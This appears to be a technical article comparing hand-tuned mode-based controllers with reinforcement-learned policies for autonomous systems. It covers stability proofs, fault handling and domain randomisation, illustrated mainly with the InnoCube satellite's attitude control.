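# Learned policies and hand-configured modes in autonomous control: adaptability and guarantees

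## Background: control loops, modes and policies

An autonomous machine such as a satellite, a drone or a driverless car holds its course using a controller, a program that turns sensor readings into commands for motors, wheels or control surfaces. Engineers can write and tune this program by hand, usually as a set of separate modes for different situations. They can also train a neural network to do the job by running it through many simulated attempts and reinforcing whatever worked. Both kinds of controller have steered satellites in orbit, and engineers often describe the choice between them as a tradeoff between guarantees and adaptability.

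### The control loop

Control engineers call the physical system being controlled the plant. It might be the boiler and rooms of a heated building, or a car under cruise control. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2006) describes a modern controller as one that senses what the plant is doing, compares that with the desired behaviour, computes a correction and applies it. Its simplest example is a thermostat, which measures the temperature, compares it with the set point and switches the heating on or off. Because heat takes time to reach the sensor, a good thermostat switches the heating off slightly before the room is warm enough.

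The observation is the set of numbers the controller receives at one moment. The action is the set of commands it sends to the actuators, such as a motor, valve or rudder, which carry them out. The plant responds and the sensors measure the response, which closes the loop. The control law is the rule that computes the action from the sensor values.

An observation rarely contains all the relevant information. Sensors add noise, and quantities such as the plant's exact mass or the friction in a bearing are usually not measured. Feedback compensates for much of this because each new observation shows the error remaining after the last action. But a badly designed feedback loop can cause oscillations or runaway motion in a plant that would be stable without it.

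A digital controller runs the loop at a fixed rate and holds each action until the next one is ready. The right rate depends on how fast the plant can go wrong. Four times a second was enough for the weather satellites discussed below, and once a second was enough for the smaller satellite used as the running example.

### A satellite turning about one axis

That satellite is InnoCube, a 4.2 kg spacecraft built by two German universities and launched in January 2025. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) reports that it carried the first learned controller to fly for a satellite's attitude, or orientation in space. InnoCube turns about three axes, but one is enough to show most of what matters. The figures below come from the paper and are rounded.

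| Quantity | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| θ | angle error: how far the satellite points away from its target | changes |
| ω | turning rate | changes |
| J | inertia: how strongly the satellite resists being turned | about 0.04 kg m² |
| u | torque on the satellite, the action | at most 2 mN·m either way |
| T | time between actions | 1 s |

The torque comes from a reaction wheel, a small flywheel on a motor. When the motor spins the wheel up in one direction, the satellite turns in the other. If nothing else disturbs the satellite, one pass through the loop changes its state as follows, with angles in radians:

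new ω = ω + (u/J)·T

new θ = θ + ω·T + (u/2J)·T²

Full torque gives 0.002/0.04 = 0.05 radians per second squared. A satellite at rest that receives full torque for one second therefore moves by 1.4 degrees and ends up turning at 2.9 degrees per second. One badly wrong action can cause an error of this size, because the controller cannot correct it until a second later. The fastest possible quarter turn takes about 11 seconds, half spent speeding up and half braking, so the controller has only about eleven actions to complete it. The wheel can store only 30 mN·m·s of angular momentum, so 15 seconds of full torque in one direction bring a wheel that started at rest to its top speed, after which it can provide no more torque in that direction.

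Whether mistakes of this size matter depends on the harm they can cause. Knight's *Safety Critical Systems* defines safety-critical systems as those whose failure could kill people, significantly damage property or harm the environment. Its examples include flight control, medical devices and nuclear systems. NASA applies a broader test to software, counting a program as safety-critical if it can contribute to a hazard, or if its job is to control a hazard, detect one or limit the damage afterwards. A small uncrewed satellite meets Knight's definition mainly because its hardware is valuable, but a controller fault can still be hazardous. Djebko and colleagues found in their failure analysis that a malfunctioning controller could spin InnoCube faster than 20 degrees per second, which would strain its flexible antennas and degrade its radio link. In the one-axis example, a controller stuck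 at full torque would push the satellite past that rate after seven seconds.

### Modes and mode logic

Designers traditionally build a controller by writing a control law for each situation they expect. The European standard *Satellite attitude and orbit control system (AOCS) requirements* (ECSS, 2013) defines a mode as a state of the control system with its own equipment and algorithms. In simpler terms, a mode is a control law with fixed settings that engineers write for a named situation.

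InnoCube's built-in pointing controller shows what such a law looks like. For one axis and small angles it comes to

u = −0.002·θ − 0.015·ω

with torque in newton metres. The first term pushes the satellite back towards the target and the second brakes it. The two constants, which engineers call gains, are the settings, and the InnoCube team tuned them by hand in simulation. Suppose the satellite is at rest, 10 degrees off target. The law gives a torque of −0.35 mN·m. One second later the error is 9.75 degrees and the satellite is turning towards the target at half a degree per second, so the braking term has begun to count and the torque drops to −0.21 mN·m. Anyone with a pocket calculator can follow the controller through the whole manoeuvre in this way, and laws this simple also lend themselves to mathematical proof.

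A single control law seldom covers a whole mission. *Attitude Determination and Control System Design for the CYGNSS MicroSatellite* (Fritz, Shoer and colleagues, 2015) describes the modes for a group of eight 25 kg satellites that measure ocean winds in tropical storms. Rate Damp stops the tumbling after release from the rocket, using only a magnetometer and torque rods, which are electromagnets that push against the Earth's magnetic field. Sun Point turns the solar panels to within 30 degrees of the Sun and keeps them there. A third mode points the antennas at the Earth to within 5 degrees and may use every sensor and actuator on board. In the fourth, Standby, the satellite more or less drifts.

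Sun Point is also the safe mode, a minimal mode that preserves the system after a fault until someone intervenes. Its designers could not count on the reaction wheels, the star tracker or the GPS receiver in an emergency, so they wrote a control law that works without them. Its pointing accuracy is poor but sufficient to keep the batteries charged.

The mode logic is the set of written rules that determine when the system leaves one mode and enters another. On these satellites, a component called the mode manager applies them. The satellite spins slowly while it faces the Sun, so it is not allowed to go straight from Sun Point to pointing at the Earth. The mode manager first returns it to Rate Damp to stop the spin. Once the turning rate is low enough, the software that estimates the satellite's precise attitude starts up, and the pointing law takes over only after those estimates have settled.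 Engineers added each of these conditions because they foresaw a way the change could go wrong.

### Policies and how a computer learns them

A policy is a function from what the system observes to what it does. It can give a single action for each observation, written a = f(o), or a probability for every possible action, written p(a|o), from which the program draws one. InnoCube's hand-tuned law is also a policy of the first form. A learned policy differs from it in where its parameters come from and how many it has.

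The function is usually a neural network, a chain of layers that each multiply their inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, add up the results and pass each sum through a fixed curve. The learned controller on InnoCube takes in 39 numbers: attitude error, turning rates, wheel speeds and magnetic field readings, most of them for both the current second and the one before, and the last wheel command. It passes them through three layers of 64 units and outputs three wheel torques. The network has about 11,000 weights, compared with two gains in the one-axis law above. The satellite's 40 MHz processor is fast enough to run it, taking 38 milliseconds, but nobody could choose that many weights by hand.

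Reinforcement learning chooses them by trial and error. A simulator plays the part of the plant. Each practice run, called an episode, starts from some attitude and lasts a set number of steps; for the final round of InnoCube's training that was 100 steps, or 100 simulated seconds. After every step a formula written by the designers returns a number, the reward, that scores what just happened. Training then adjusts the weights so as to raise the expected total

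r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, slightly below one, makes later rewards count for less. With InnoCube's value of 0.95, a reward 20 seconds away counts for about a third of an immediate one.

Designers use the reward to specify the behaviour they want, and writing it takes some of the care that would otherwise go into a control law. Djebko and colleagues gave a high reward for pointing within about one degree of the target, a moderate one for getting closer and a negative one for drifting away. When the satellite's operators later limited the turning rate, the team added a penalty for turning faster than 10 degrees per second. They also penalised abrupt changes of torque, because otherwise the policy might have earned its reward by switching the wheels between extremes. The final round of training, which included both penalties, ran for a billion steps, or about 32 years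 of satellite time.

An algorithm adjusts the network's weights. A common choice, and the basis of the one used for InnoCube, is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it. For continuous actions such as torques, the network outputs a mean action, and the program draws the actual action at random from a bell curve centred on that mean. PPO alternates between gathering a batch of these draws in simulation and using them to update the weights.

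Suppose the satellite is again at rest, 10 degrees off target. The half-trained network gives a mean torque of −0.30 mN·m with a standard deviation of 0.20, and the torque drawn is −0.50. A second network, used only in training, has predicted how much reward should follow from this situation. If the actual reward is higher, the draw has a positive advantage, and the update shifts the weights so that torques near −0.50 become more likely in similar situations; if it is lower, they become less likely. The algorithm tries variations on the current policy and moves towards those that turn out better than expected, without ever being given the correct torque.

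One lucky draw could pull the policy a long way off course, and PPO limits this. Let q be the probability density of the drawn action under the new weights divided by its density under the old ones, and let A be the advantage. PPO maximises the average of

min( q·A, clip(q, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A )

where "clip" cuts q off at the two limits and ε is typically 0.2. For a good action the gain stops growing once the action has become 1.2 times as likely as before. In the example that happens when the mean has moved from −0.30 to about −0.34 mN·m (if the spread stays the same), and any further movement has to wait for fresh draws. The limit makes a large difference in practice. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it.

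Randomness is therefore how the policy improves. It usually decreases during training, according to OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*, a guide to the algorithm, because the updates increasingly favour actions that have already led to rewards. The guide warns that training can get stuck as a result, on a policy that is better than similar policies but still far from the best.

When training ends, engineers usually freeze the weights. Djebko and colleagues trained their network entirely on the ground, sent it to the satellite as a file of about 105 kB, and did no further training on board. A frozen policy can respond to a change in the plant only through its observations, and only in ways it learned during training, so the team varied the simulated satellite's inertia by up to 15% while training the network. The frozen network still outputs a mean action, and engineers decide whether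 the deployed program uses that mean or samples randomly around it.

### The claim about adaptability and guarantees

People who compare the two kinds of controller often claim that a learned policy copes better with unanticipated situations, meaning conditions for which the designers wrote no mode. An example is a reaction wheel that stops responding to commands for several seconds, if no mode covers that fault. Mode logic can only choose among the control laws it has, so the system either continues with a law that no longer fits or falls back to its safe mode. A learned policy returns an action for any observation, and supporters of learned control expect that action to be sensible more often than not.

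The other half of this view is that a learned policy acts non-deterministically, so using one means giving up the guarantees that safety-critical systems need. A guarantee here is a statement about behaviour that can be proved from stated assumptions. For the one-axis satellite, it might be that from any start at rest within 30 degrees of the target, the turning rate never exceeds 20 degrees per second, provided that the inertia is within 15% of its nominal value and the wheel delivers the commanded torque. A thousand manoeuvres without a fault would be good evidence for that statement, but they would not prove it.

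## Hand-configured modes and what can be proved about them

The example guarantee for the one-axis satellite, that its turning rate stays below 20 degrees per second, has a short proof if a single mode stays active. Proofs about sets of modes are harder because badly timed switches between stable modes can make a plant unstable. All of these proofs also depend on engineers having foreseen the right situations and entered the right settings.

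### The parts of a mode system

Control theorists study mode systems as hybrid systems, so named because they combine continuous motion with sudden jumps from one mode to another. Heemels, De Schutter and colleagues (2010), in *Stability analysis and controller synthesis for hybrid dynamical systems*, give a formal definition. Slightly simplified, a mode system consists of:

- a finite list of modes, each with its own control law
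- a list of the permitted changes from one mode to another
- for each permitted change, a condition on the state (a guard) that must hold before the change can happen
- for each mode, the set of states in which it may stay active
- the modes and states in which the system may start

Their example is a thermostat with two modes. With the heating on, the room warms towards 30 degrees, and with it off, the room cools towards 10. The guards switch the heating off at 21 degrees and on again at 19. Predicting the next few minutes requires knowing the mode as well as the temperature, since a room at 20 degrees may be warming or cooling. The gap between the guards also matters, because if both were set at exactly 20 degrees, the heating in the model would switch on and off infinitely fast.

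Fault detection adds further guards, most of which lead to the safe mode. A typical guard compares a sensor reading with the range engineers expect. Nagano and Schaub write in *Enhancing Fault Resilience in RL-Based Satellite Autonomous Task Scheduling* that a satellite usually enters its safe mode when a reading is out of range, and the mission's work stops until the fault is resolved. This protects the satellite, but the mission can lose a lot of data.

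### A proof for one control law

InnoCube's hand-tuned law has the form

u = −kp·θ − kd·ω

with kp = 0.002 and kd = 0.015. The torque changes the turning rate according to J·dω/dt = u, and the turning rate changes the angle according to dθ/dt = ω.

The standard way to prove that such a system settles comes from the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, and it does not require solving the equations. One looks for a function of the state that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and never rises as the plant moves. This is a Lyapunov function, the best-known kind of certificate, which is a function whose properties prove stability or safety. For the satellite, a suitable choice is

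V = ½·J·ω² + ½·kp·θ²

The first term is the satellite's energy of rotation. The second is the energy that a spring of stiffness kp would store if someone twisted it by the angle θ. The rate of change of V is

dV/dt = ω·(J·dω/dt) + kp·θ·(dθ/dt)

= ω·(−kp·θ − kd·ω) + kp·θ·ω

= −kd·ω²

The spring terms cancel, leaving only the braking term. This term is never positive, so V never rises. V stays constant only while the satellite is at rest. If the satellite is at rest away from the target, the law still applies a torque of −kp·θ, which sets it turning again, and V falls again. The satellite can remain at rest only at the target, so it settles there. The argument works for any positive gains and any inertia.

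V also limits the turning rate. A satellite that starts at rest at an angle θ₀ has V = ½·kp·θ₀², and the energy of rotation can never exceed that amount. It follows that

|ω| ≤ θ₀·√(kp/J)

If the satellite starts 30 degrees off target, with InnoCube's gain of 0.002 and an inertia 15% below nominal, the limit is 7.3 degrees per second, well below the 20 degrees per second in the example guarantee.

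The proof assumes that the torque adjusts continuously, whereas InnoCube's computer updates it only once a second. Putting the law into the step-by-step equations of motion, with T seconds between updates, shows that the satellite settles exactly when

kp·T/2 < kd < 2J/T

With one-second updates, the condition becomes 0.001 < 0.015 < 0.08, which the hand-tuned gains satisfy by a wide margin. The turning rate in the 30-degree manoeuvre then peaks at about 3 degrees per second. With updates every six seconds, the upper limit drops to 0.013 and the same gains no longer satisfy the condition. The satellite then swings from side to side, 40% further after each update.

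Several other assumptions are easy to overlook because they do not appear in the algebra. The table shows what happens when each one is broken, calculated for the one-axis satellite.

| Assumption | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| The gyroscope reports the true turning rate | If it sticks at zero the braking term vanishes, and with one-second updates the swings grow by 1.2% a second |
| The wheel delivers the commanded torque | A dead wheel leaves the satellite turning at whatever rate it already had |
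| The law never needs more than 2 mN·m | If the satellite is over 57 degrees off target and still turning away, V rises |
| The wheel has speed in reserve | A wheel that starts at rest cannot stop a tumble faster than 43 degrees per second |
| Nothing else turns the satellite | A steady outside torque of 0.035 mN·m holds it 1 degree off target |

Breaking an assumption does not always cause a failure. A satellite with limited torque may well settle from 90 degrees, but showing this requires a different proof.

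### Stable modes that are unstable together

Suppose engineers have proved that every mode settles by itself. The system as a whole can still run away, as an example by the control theorist Michael Branicky shows. Heemels and colleagues reproduce it with numbers ten times larger than those below, which gives the same paths at ten times the speed. The plant has two state variables, x₁ and x₂, and two modes:

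mode 1: dx₁/dt = −0.1·x₁ + x₂ and dx₂/dt = −10·x₁ − 0.1·x₂

mode 2: dx₁/dt = −0.1·x₁ + 10·x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₁ − 0.1·x₂

With x₁ on the horizontal axis and x₂ on the vertical axis, the state under either mode alone goes clockwise around the origin once every two seconds and gets 18% closer with each turn. The path in mode 1 is an ellipse about three times as high as it is wide. In mode 2 the ellipse is turned by 90 degrees.

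The mode logic could choose mode 2 whenever x₁ and x₂ have the same sign, and mode 1 otherwise. Starting from x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, mode 2 carries the state along its flat ellipse to x₁ = 3.0. Mode 1 then carries it down the tall ellipse to x₂ = −9.1. Each quarter turn roughly triples the distance from the origin, so after a full turn, which takes two seconds, the state is about 82 times as far from the origin as it began. If the two modes in the rule are swapped, each quarter turn shrinks the distance by about the same factor, and the plant settles much faster than it would under either mode alone.

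Similarly, a lightly braked satellite would cross its target faster each time if its controller pulled weakly while the error was growing and strongly while it was shrinking. But careful switching can also stabilise a plant even when each of its modes is unstable, as Lin and Antsaklis (2009) point out in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems*.

One way to rule out the problem is to find a single Lyapunov function that decreases in every mode. The plant is then stable however often the modes change. For example, the satellite's modes with the same kp but different braking strengths share the function V above, so the controller can switch between gentle and firm braking at any time. Branicky's two modes cannot share such a function, because some switching rules make the state diverge.

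Another way is to switch slowly. A dwell time is the minimum period that the system must spend in a mode before leaving it. For Branicky's modes, take

V₁ = 10·x₁² + x₂² and V₂ = x₁² + 10·x₂²

While its own mode is active, each function decays in proportion to e^(−0.2t). At a change of mode the analysis has to pass from one function to the other, and the new one can be up to ten times as large as the old. The stay in each mode must be long enough to cancel that jump:

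τ > ln(10)/0.2 ≈ 11.5 seconds

The theorem in Heemels and colleagues' survey applies this limit to the average stay, so the system may make a few quick changes if longer stays make up for them. The limit is conservative because it covers the worst possible order of changes, and many orders would be safe with shorter stays.

The reliability of a dwell time depends on the accuracy of the model used to calculate it. If the damping in both of Branicky's modes were half as strong, the calculation would give 23 seconds. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (Abbaszadeh Chekan, Etesami and Langbort, 2026) notes that calculating a suitable dwell time typically requires full knowledge of the plant. Its algorithm estimates the dwell time from data during operation, for plants that obey linear equations with unknown coefficients.

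Waiting also conflicts with fault handling. A satellite whose wheel has just run away should not spend eleven seconds in the wrong mode because it changed modes a moment ago. The averaged version of the rule helps because it permits an occasional urgent change. A safe mode also normally stays active until someone intervenes, so automatic switching stops. The safe mode's own proof is then enough, provided that it covers the state in which the satellite entered the mode.

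Engineers who know the order in which their modes will run can use a weaker test for stability. Branicky (1993), in *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems*, gives each mode its own Lyapunov function and proves that the plant is stable if, on every return to a mode, that mode's function is lower than when the system last left it. Branicky (1995), in *Studies in Hybrid Systems*, used similar theory to analyse a scheme common in aircraft for switching between two conventional controllers. He proved that the scheme is stable in a realistic set of cases, where engineers had previously relied on extensive simulation.

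### Why lists of faults run out

None of these results establishes whether the active mode suits the situation. If n faults can occur independently, the plant can be in 2ⁿ different conditions, which is 1,024 for ten faults and more than a million for twenty.

Nagano and Schaub's simulated satellite has four reaction wheels, one of them a spare. A wheel may become uncontrollable, receive too little power, suffer extra friction or have a faulty speed sensor. If each wheel is either healthy or has one of these faults, there are 625 combinations, without counting differences in severity. Discussing what to include in the training of a learned policy, Nagano and Schaub conclude that modelling every real fault is infeasible. An engineer listing modes by hand faces the same difficulty.

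In practice, nobody writes a mode for each combination. Designers can consider at most two faults at a time, which leaves 210 cases for twenty possible faults. They can also write a mode that relies on very little equipment. The safe mode of the CYGNSS storm satellites does without three kinds of equipment, so one control law covers all eight combinations of failures in them. A simple law with few assumptions is the best way for hand-configured control to handle unforeseen faults, but the satellite stops doing its job while in this mode.

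To switch to the right mode, the controller must identify the fault, and different faults can look the same. Suppose the one-axis satellite again starts from rest, 10 degrees off target. One second later it should be turning at half a degree per second, but the gyroscope still reads zero. The wheel may be dead, in which case the controller should stop using it. Or the gyroscope may be stuck, in which case the wheel is working and the satellite is turning without braking. A control law written for one fault would be useless or harmful for the other.

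A range check would not detect either fault, because zero is a normal turning rate. To tell the faults apart, the detection program needs another source of data, such as a star tracker that shows whether the angle is changing. If that source is missing or has also failed, the sensible choice is a mode that needs neither the wheel nor the gyroscope, provided the engineers have written one.

### Settings that are safe alone and unsafe together

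A proof for a control law applies to particular gains, and someone still has to enter them correctly. Software usually checks each setting against an allowed range, but this can miss bad combinations. Suppose the satellite's program accepts any kp from 0.001 to 0.02 and any kd from 0.005 to 0.05. With one-second updates, about 97% of the possible pairs are stable. But with the largest kp and the smallest kd, the satellite swings back and forth, and the swings grow by 6% a second. An engineer who tested each gain over its full range while leaving the other at InnoCube's value would miss the problem.

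The same kind of error exists in ArduPilot, an open-source flight control program that many drone manufacturers use. In *Control Parameters Considered Harmful*, Han, Ma and colleagues (2021) studied 20 ArduPilot settings that affect how a drone tilts and turns. They trained a neural network on records of stable flights to predict the drone's next movement. They then used a search program to look for combinations of settings that would push the prediction far from the recorded movement, and tested the suspicious ones in a flight simulator.

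The search examined 46,500 combinations and flagged 2,319, of which the team confirmed 2,036 as faulty, even though every value was within its official range. Because the program was looking for bad combinations, these figures don't show how often ordinary users would see failures. In 968 cases the drone risked needing more thrust than its motors could provide, and in 500 it strayed from its route. The team also tried 106 of the faulty combinations on real drones, which left their routes or crashed.

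ArduPilot's pre-flight checks rejected another 564 combinations of settings, but the program accepted them if an operator sent them while the drone was in the air.

A fallback mode protects against bad settings only if it does not depend on those settings. In one of the real flights, the drone was flying away from its planned route, so the operator switched it to land mode. It could not stabilise itself, and the flight log recorded an error in the change of mode. In another flight, the drone kept switching between hovering and landing without managing to land.

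Narrower ranges reduce the danger but also limit what the drone can do. Han and colleagues present three sets of ranges. The strictest covers 28 of the combinations they tested, one of which is unstable. The loosest covers 236, of which 133 are unstable. A user who needs steep angles or high speeds for a mission may have to accept some of that risk. Hand-configured controllers therefore also involve a tradeoff between adaptability and guarantees.

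### A planned response that could not keep up

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and left traffic lights dark on major roads. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's driverless taxis, which operate in the city, treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes request a confirmation check before proceeding. Other parts of the driving software may be learned, but this rule and the confirmation procedure are written responses to a situation the company expected.

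The rule worked many times that day, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions. But so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited too long for an answer and added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reported videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo then paused the service, had its cars pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

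Such a backlog can grow suddenly. Suppose a confirmation service can answer 40 requests a minute. It keeps up when 35 arrive each minute, but if 60 arrive each minute, 600 requests are waiting after half an hour, and a car that joins the queue at that point waits 15 minutes. The individual junctions are the same in both cases, and a test with one car at one dark traffic light would have succeeded in either.

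Some robotaxis were also blocking others, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, so clearing the streets could mean moving particular cars first. That is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent. Counting faults as independent similarly overlooks that one power cut can cause thousands of them at once.

Waymo says the confirmation procedure dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages. The company's remedy is to give the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can proceed more decisively. This adds a situation to the list only after an outage has revealed it. Philip Koopman, a computer engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require a company that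 mishandles a blackout to prove that its cars would cope with an earthquake. Such a proof would have to cover the whole fleet and the people or systems supporting it, as well as the rule inside each car.

### The scope of a mode's guarantee

For the one-axis satellite, the full guarantee is a conditional statement. The conditions are that:

- the satellite obeys the equations of motion, with an inertia no more than 15% from its nominal value and no outside torque
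- the sensors are accurate and the wheel delivers the commanded torque
- the gains are 0.002 and 0.015, and the computer updates the torque every second
- the mode takes over with the satellite at rest, within 30 degrees of its target, and stays in charge

If all of this holds, the turning rate never exceeds 7.3 degrees per second and the satellite settles on its target. This is true for every starting angle in the range, including untested ones.

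For a complete mode system, engineers must also show that each guard allows entry to a mode only from states covered by that mode's proof, and that switching between modes cannot produce the kind of cumulative growth seen in Branicky's example. After a fault, the detection system must select a mode whose assumptions still hold. An unanticipated situation usually breaks one of these conditions or leaves engineers unable to check it. The plant may still behave well, but the proof is no longer a reason to expect that.

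The guarantee also covers only the property that the engineers chose to prove. A satellite in safe mode can keep its batteries charged indefinitely without taking any measurements. A driverless car that waits for confirmation at a dark junction can obey a rule against entering without permission while blocking the ambulance behind it.

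## How a learned policy can handle a situation nobody listed

A mode covers the situations its engineers named, while a learned policy covers the conditions its simulator produced during training, which usually include many that nobody named. A situation that no mode covers may therefore have appeared in the policy's training, but it may also be missing from both.

### Unanticipated by whom?

Consider three surprises for the one-axis satellite, none of which has a mode of its own.

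The satellite's inertia may turn out to be 10% higher than planned. Djebko and colleagues trained their network on a range of inertias that includes this value.

The reaction wheel may not respond to commands for the first 20 seconds. The simulated wheels always responded at once, so this delay is outside the trained range, but the plant is still of the same kind. A satellite drifting at one degree per second will have turned 20 degrees by the time the wheel starts, and the controller then performs an ordinary manoeuvre from an ordinary starting point. InnoCube's real wheels had random delays of up to about 20 seconds, and the learned controller handled them in orbit.

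Or a technician may have connected the wheel in reverse, so that every command turns the satellite the wrong way. This is a new kind of plant, because an action that reduced the error in every training episode now increases it.

| Surprise | Did training cover it? | What the hand-tuned law does |
|---|---|---|
| Inertia 10% too high | Yes | Settles on the target |
| Wheel starts 20 seconds late | No, but the states afterwards are familiar | Drifts for 20 seconds, then settles |
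| Wheel reversed | No | From rest, 10 degrees off target, passes 20 degrees per second after ten seconds |

The hand-tuned law can handle two of the three cases. Its stability proof holds unless the inertia value is far too small, and the law stores nothing about the time it spent waiting. A controller can therefore handle some situations without a dedicated mode, so a learned policy's success with slightly wrong inertia is weak evidence that the policy is more adaptable.

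### Acting without a diagnosis

A learned policy acts on sensor readings whether or not anyone has identified what went wrong, so it does not need the diagnosis that mode logic depends on.

*Imitation Learning for Satellite Attitude Control Under Unknown Perturbations* (Zhang, Peng and Bai, 2025) describes a policy trained to turn a satellite's antenna back to its target after an undiagnosed failure. In one simulated fault, only a fixed share of each commanded torque reaches the satellite and the rest is random. The policy is not told which fault has occurred, but in preliminary tests it held the antenna steady under most of the disturbances.

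A network returns an action even when the wheel is reversed, so returning one does not show that it can handle the fault. A diagnosis still helps when one is available. Nagano and Schaub trained policies that choose a satellite's next task, such as photographing a target or charging the battery. When a wheel failed completely, a policy trained without wheel faults lost most of its performance. Among the policies trained with such faults, one that received the number of the failed wheel collected more reward than one that received only a signal that some wheel had failed. *Zero-Shot Adaptation to Robot Structural Damage via Natural Language-Informed Kinodynamics Modeling* (2026) gives its model both a description of the damage and two seconds of recent motion.

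The reward is the other reason a policy can depart from the usual procedure. A control law specifies how much torque to apply for a given error, while InnoCube's reward mainly scores the result. If a heavier satellite needs a different pattern of torques, training can find it without anyone writing it down. Penalties such as InnoCube's for abrupt changes of torque still restrict the method.

### Training on many plants

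Domain randomisation means varying the simulated plant during training. At the start of each episode the simulator draws a set of hidden properties, written ξ, which might include inertia, friction and sensor noise. Training then looks for the policy with the highest average

E over ξ of [ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … ]

so a policy that suits only the nominal plant scores badly. The idea is older than deep learning. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), a review, traces it to work from 1995 that added random noise to a robot's sensors and actuators during learning. Newer methods mostly vary the parameters of the simulator itself.

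Training a network on a range of conditions can prepare it for events that nobody thought of. The InnoCube satellite is unexpectedly magnetic, so the Earth's field twists it. The team planned to cancel this effect with two sets of electromagnets, and they trained the network with cancellation errors of up to 25%. They later dropped the software update needed to run both sets, for safety reasons. The error with only one set was still within 25%, so the network needed no retraining.

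The method's weakness is that it maximises average reward. If one simulated plant in a hundred has a reversed wheel, a policy that always fails on it loses only about 1% of the available reward, so training may not correct the failure. Nagano and Schaub warn that when training mixes several faults, the policy may adapt to the frequent ones and neglect a rare but critical one.

### Practising recovery

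Random actions during training also take the plant into states that a competent controller would avoid. In the PPO example above, the torque had a standard deviation of 0.20 mN·m, enough to change the satellite's turning rate by about 0.3 degrees per second in one step. A run of unlucky draws leaves the satellite turning the wrong way, and the policy then earns reward for correcting the turn. InnoCube's team gave the policy more of this practice by starting episodes with random turning rates of up to 5 degrees per second on each axis.

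Exploration is uneven, however. A policy is less reliable in states it rarely visited during training, as Lecerf, Yemdji Tchassi and Michiardi (2022) point out in *Safer Autonomous Driving in a Stochastic, Partially-Observable Environment by Hierarchical Contingency Planning*. They trained two policies for a simulated car turning left across traffic, a fast one and an alternative for when other drivers behave unexpectedly. The alternative has to take over mid-manoeuvre, in states it would seldom reach by itself. They therefore started half of the alternative's training episodes from states recorded while the fast policy was driving.

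The rules for ending an episode also limit what a policy can practise. The simulator for one walking robot discussed below stopped the episode as soon as the body rolled more than 23 degrees, so the policy practised avoiding falls but never getting up from one.

### Inferring the plant from its response

A policy that sees only the current angle and turning rate cannot tell a reversed wheel from a normal one. At rest, 10 degrees off target, both satellites produce the same observation, so both get the same torque. They differ only in how they respond to it. A controller that remembers its last command and the previous turning rate can use that difference:

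1. The controller commands −0.35 mN·m, as it would for a normal satellite.
2. One second later, a normal satellite would be turning towards the target at half a degree per second. This one is turning away at that rate, and its error has grown to 10.25 degrees.
3. The controller compares its last command with the change in turning rate. They have opposite signs, so the wheel must be reversed, unless some strong outside torque is acting.
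4. The controller flips the sign of its next command and sends +0.49 mN·m, which the reversed wheel turns into −0.49. After another second the error is 10.4 degrees and the satellite is moving back towards the target.

As a formula, let s be +1 if the last command and the change in turning rate have the same sign, and −1 if they do not. The controller then uses

u = −s·(0.002·θ + 0.015·ω)

The weights stay frozen throughout, and only the remembered numbers change.

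The inputs to InnoCube's network include the last wheel command and two successive turning rates, which are all this calculation needs, but its training never rewarded using them this way. Varying the inertia by 15% makes the response to a command at most 18% stronger or 13% weaker than normal, and never reverses it. From such examples, a network might learn that a weak response calls for more torque. If it extended that rule to a response in the wrong direction, it would apply more torque in the wrong direction. Djebko and colleagues mention that neural networks tend to do well within the range of their training examples and fail outside it.

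If the simulator reversed the wheel in half of the episodes, any policy that ignored the comparison would lose reward in many of them, so the updates would favour weights that use the comparison. The inference has to be part of training, though nobody has to program it.

How long the memory must last depends on the noise. In the example, the change of half a degree per second is about 40 times the random noise in InnoCube's gyroscopes. But when the satellite is only a tenth of a degree off target, the normal torque changes the turning rate by 0.005 degrees per second, which is less than the noise. The policy then needs information from earlier steps that two stacked observations no longer contain. A recurrent network keeps this information by carrying a set of numbers forward from each step to the next.

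Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give a small example in which the need for memory is provable. The plant has one state variable:

new x = a·x + u, where a is either 1.1 or −1.1

Without control, x grows in size by 10% a step in both cases. A memoryless linear law u = k·x multiplies x by a + k each step, so x shrinks only if a + k lies between −1 and 1. This requires a negative k for a = 1.1 and a positive k for a = −1.1, so no single k works for both. The law u = −0.21·(previous x) stabilises both plants, and x eventually shrinks by about 15% a step. The previous x tends to have the same sign as the current one when a is 1.1 and the opposite sign when a is −1.1, so the correction counteracts the growth in both cases.

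The reversed wheel is harder to handle. A fixed linear formula, however long its memory, responds to a steady error with a steady torque in one direction, which is wrong for one of the two wirings. The rule with s avoids this problem because it multiplies the command by the response, which makes it nonlinear. A neural network can approximate such a rule.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, prove a more general result. They compare the policy that is best on average over a set of simulated plants with the policy that is best for the real one, and call the difference in total reward the gap. For M plants and H steps the gap is at most of the order of

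D·√(M³·H·log(MH))

where D limits how long it takes, on average, to get from any state to any other. Because the gap grows roughly with the square root of H, the loss per step shrinks as the task goes on. If the plants respond clearly differently to at least one action, the gap grows much more slowly still, since the policy can identify the plant early and then control it properly.

The proof assumes that the real plant is in the simulated set, that training found the best policy for that set, and that mistakes are recoverable, which is why D has to be finite. If mistakes are not recoverable, the gap can grow in proportion to H, as it can for a policy that learns nothing from its experience. A satellite can recover from turning the wrong way for one second, but a drone near the ground may crash in that time.

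### Robots that adapt by remembering

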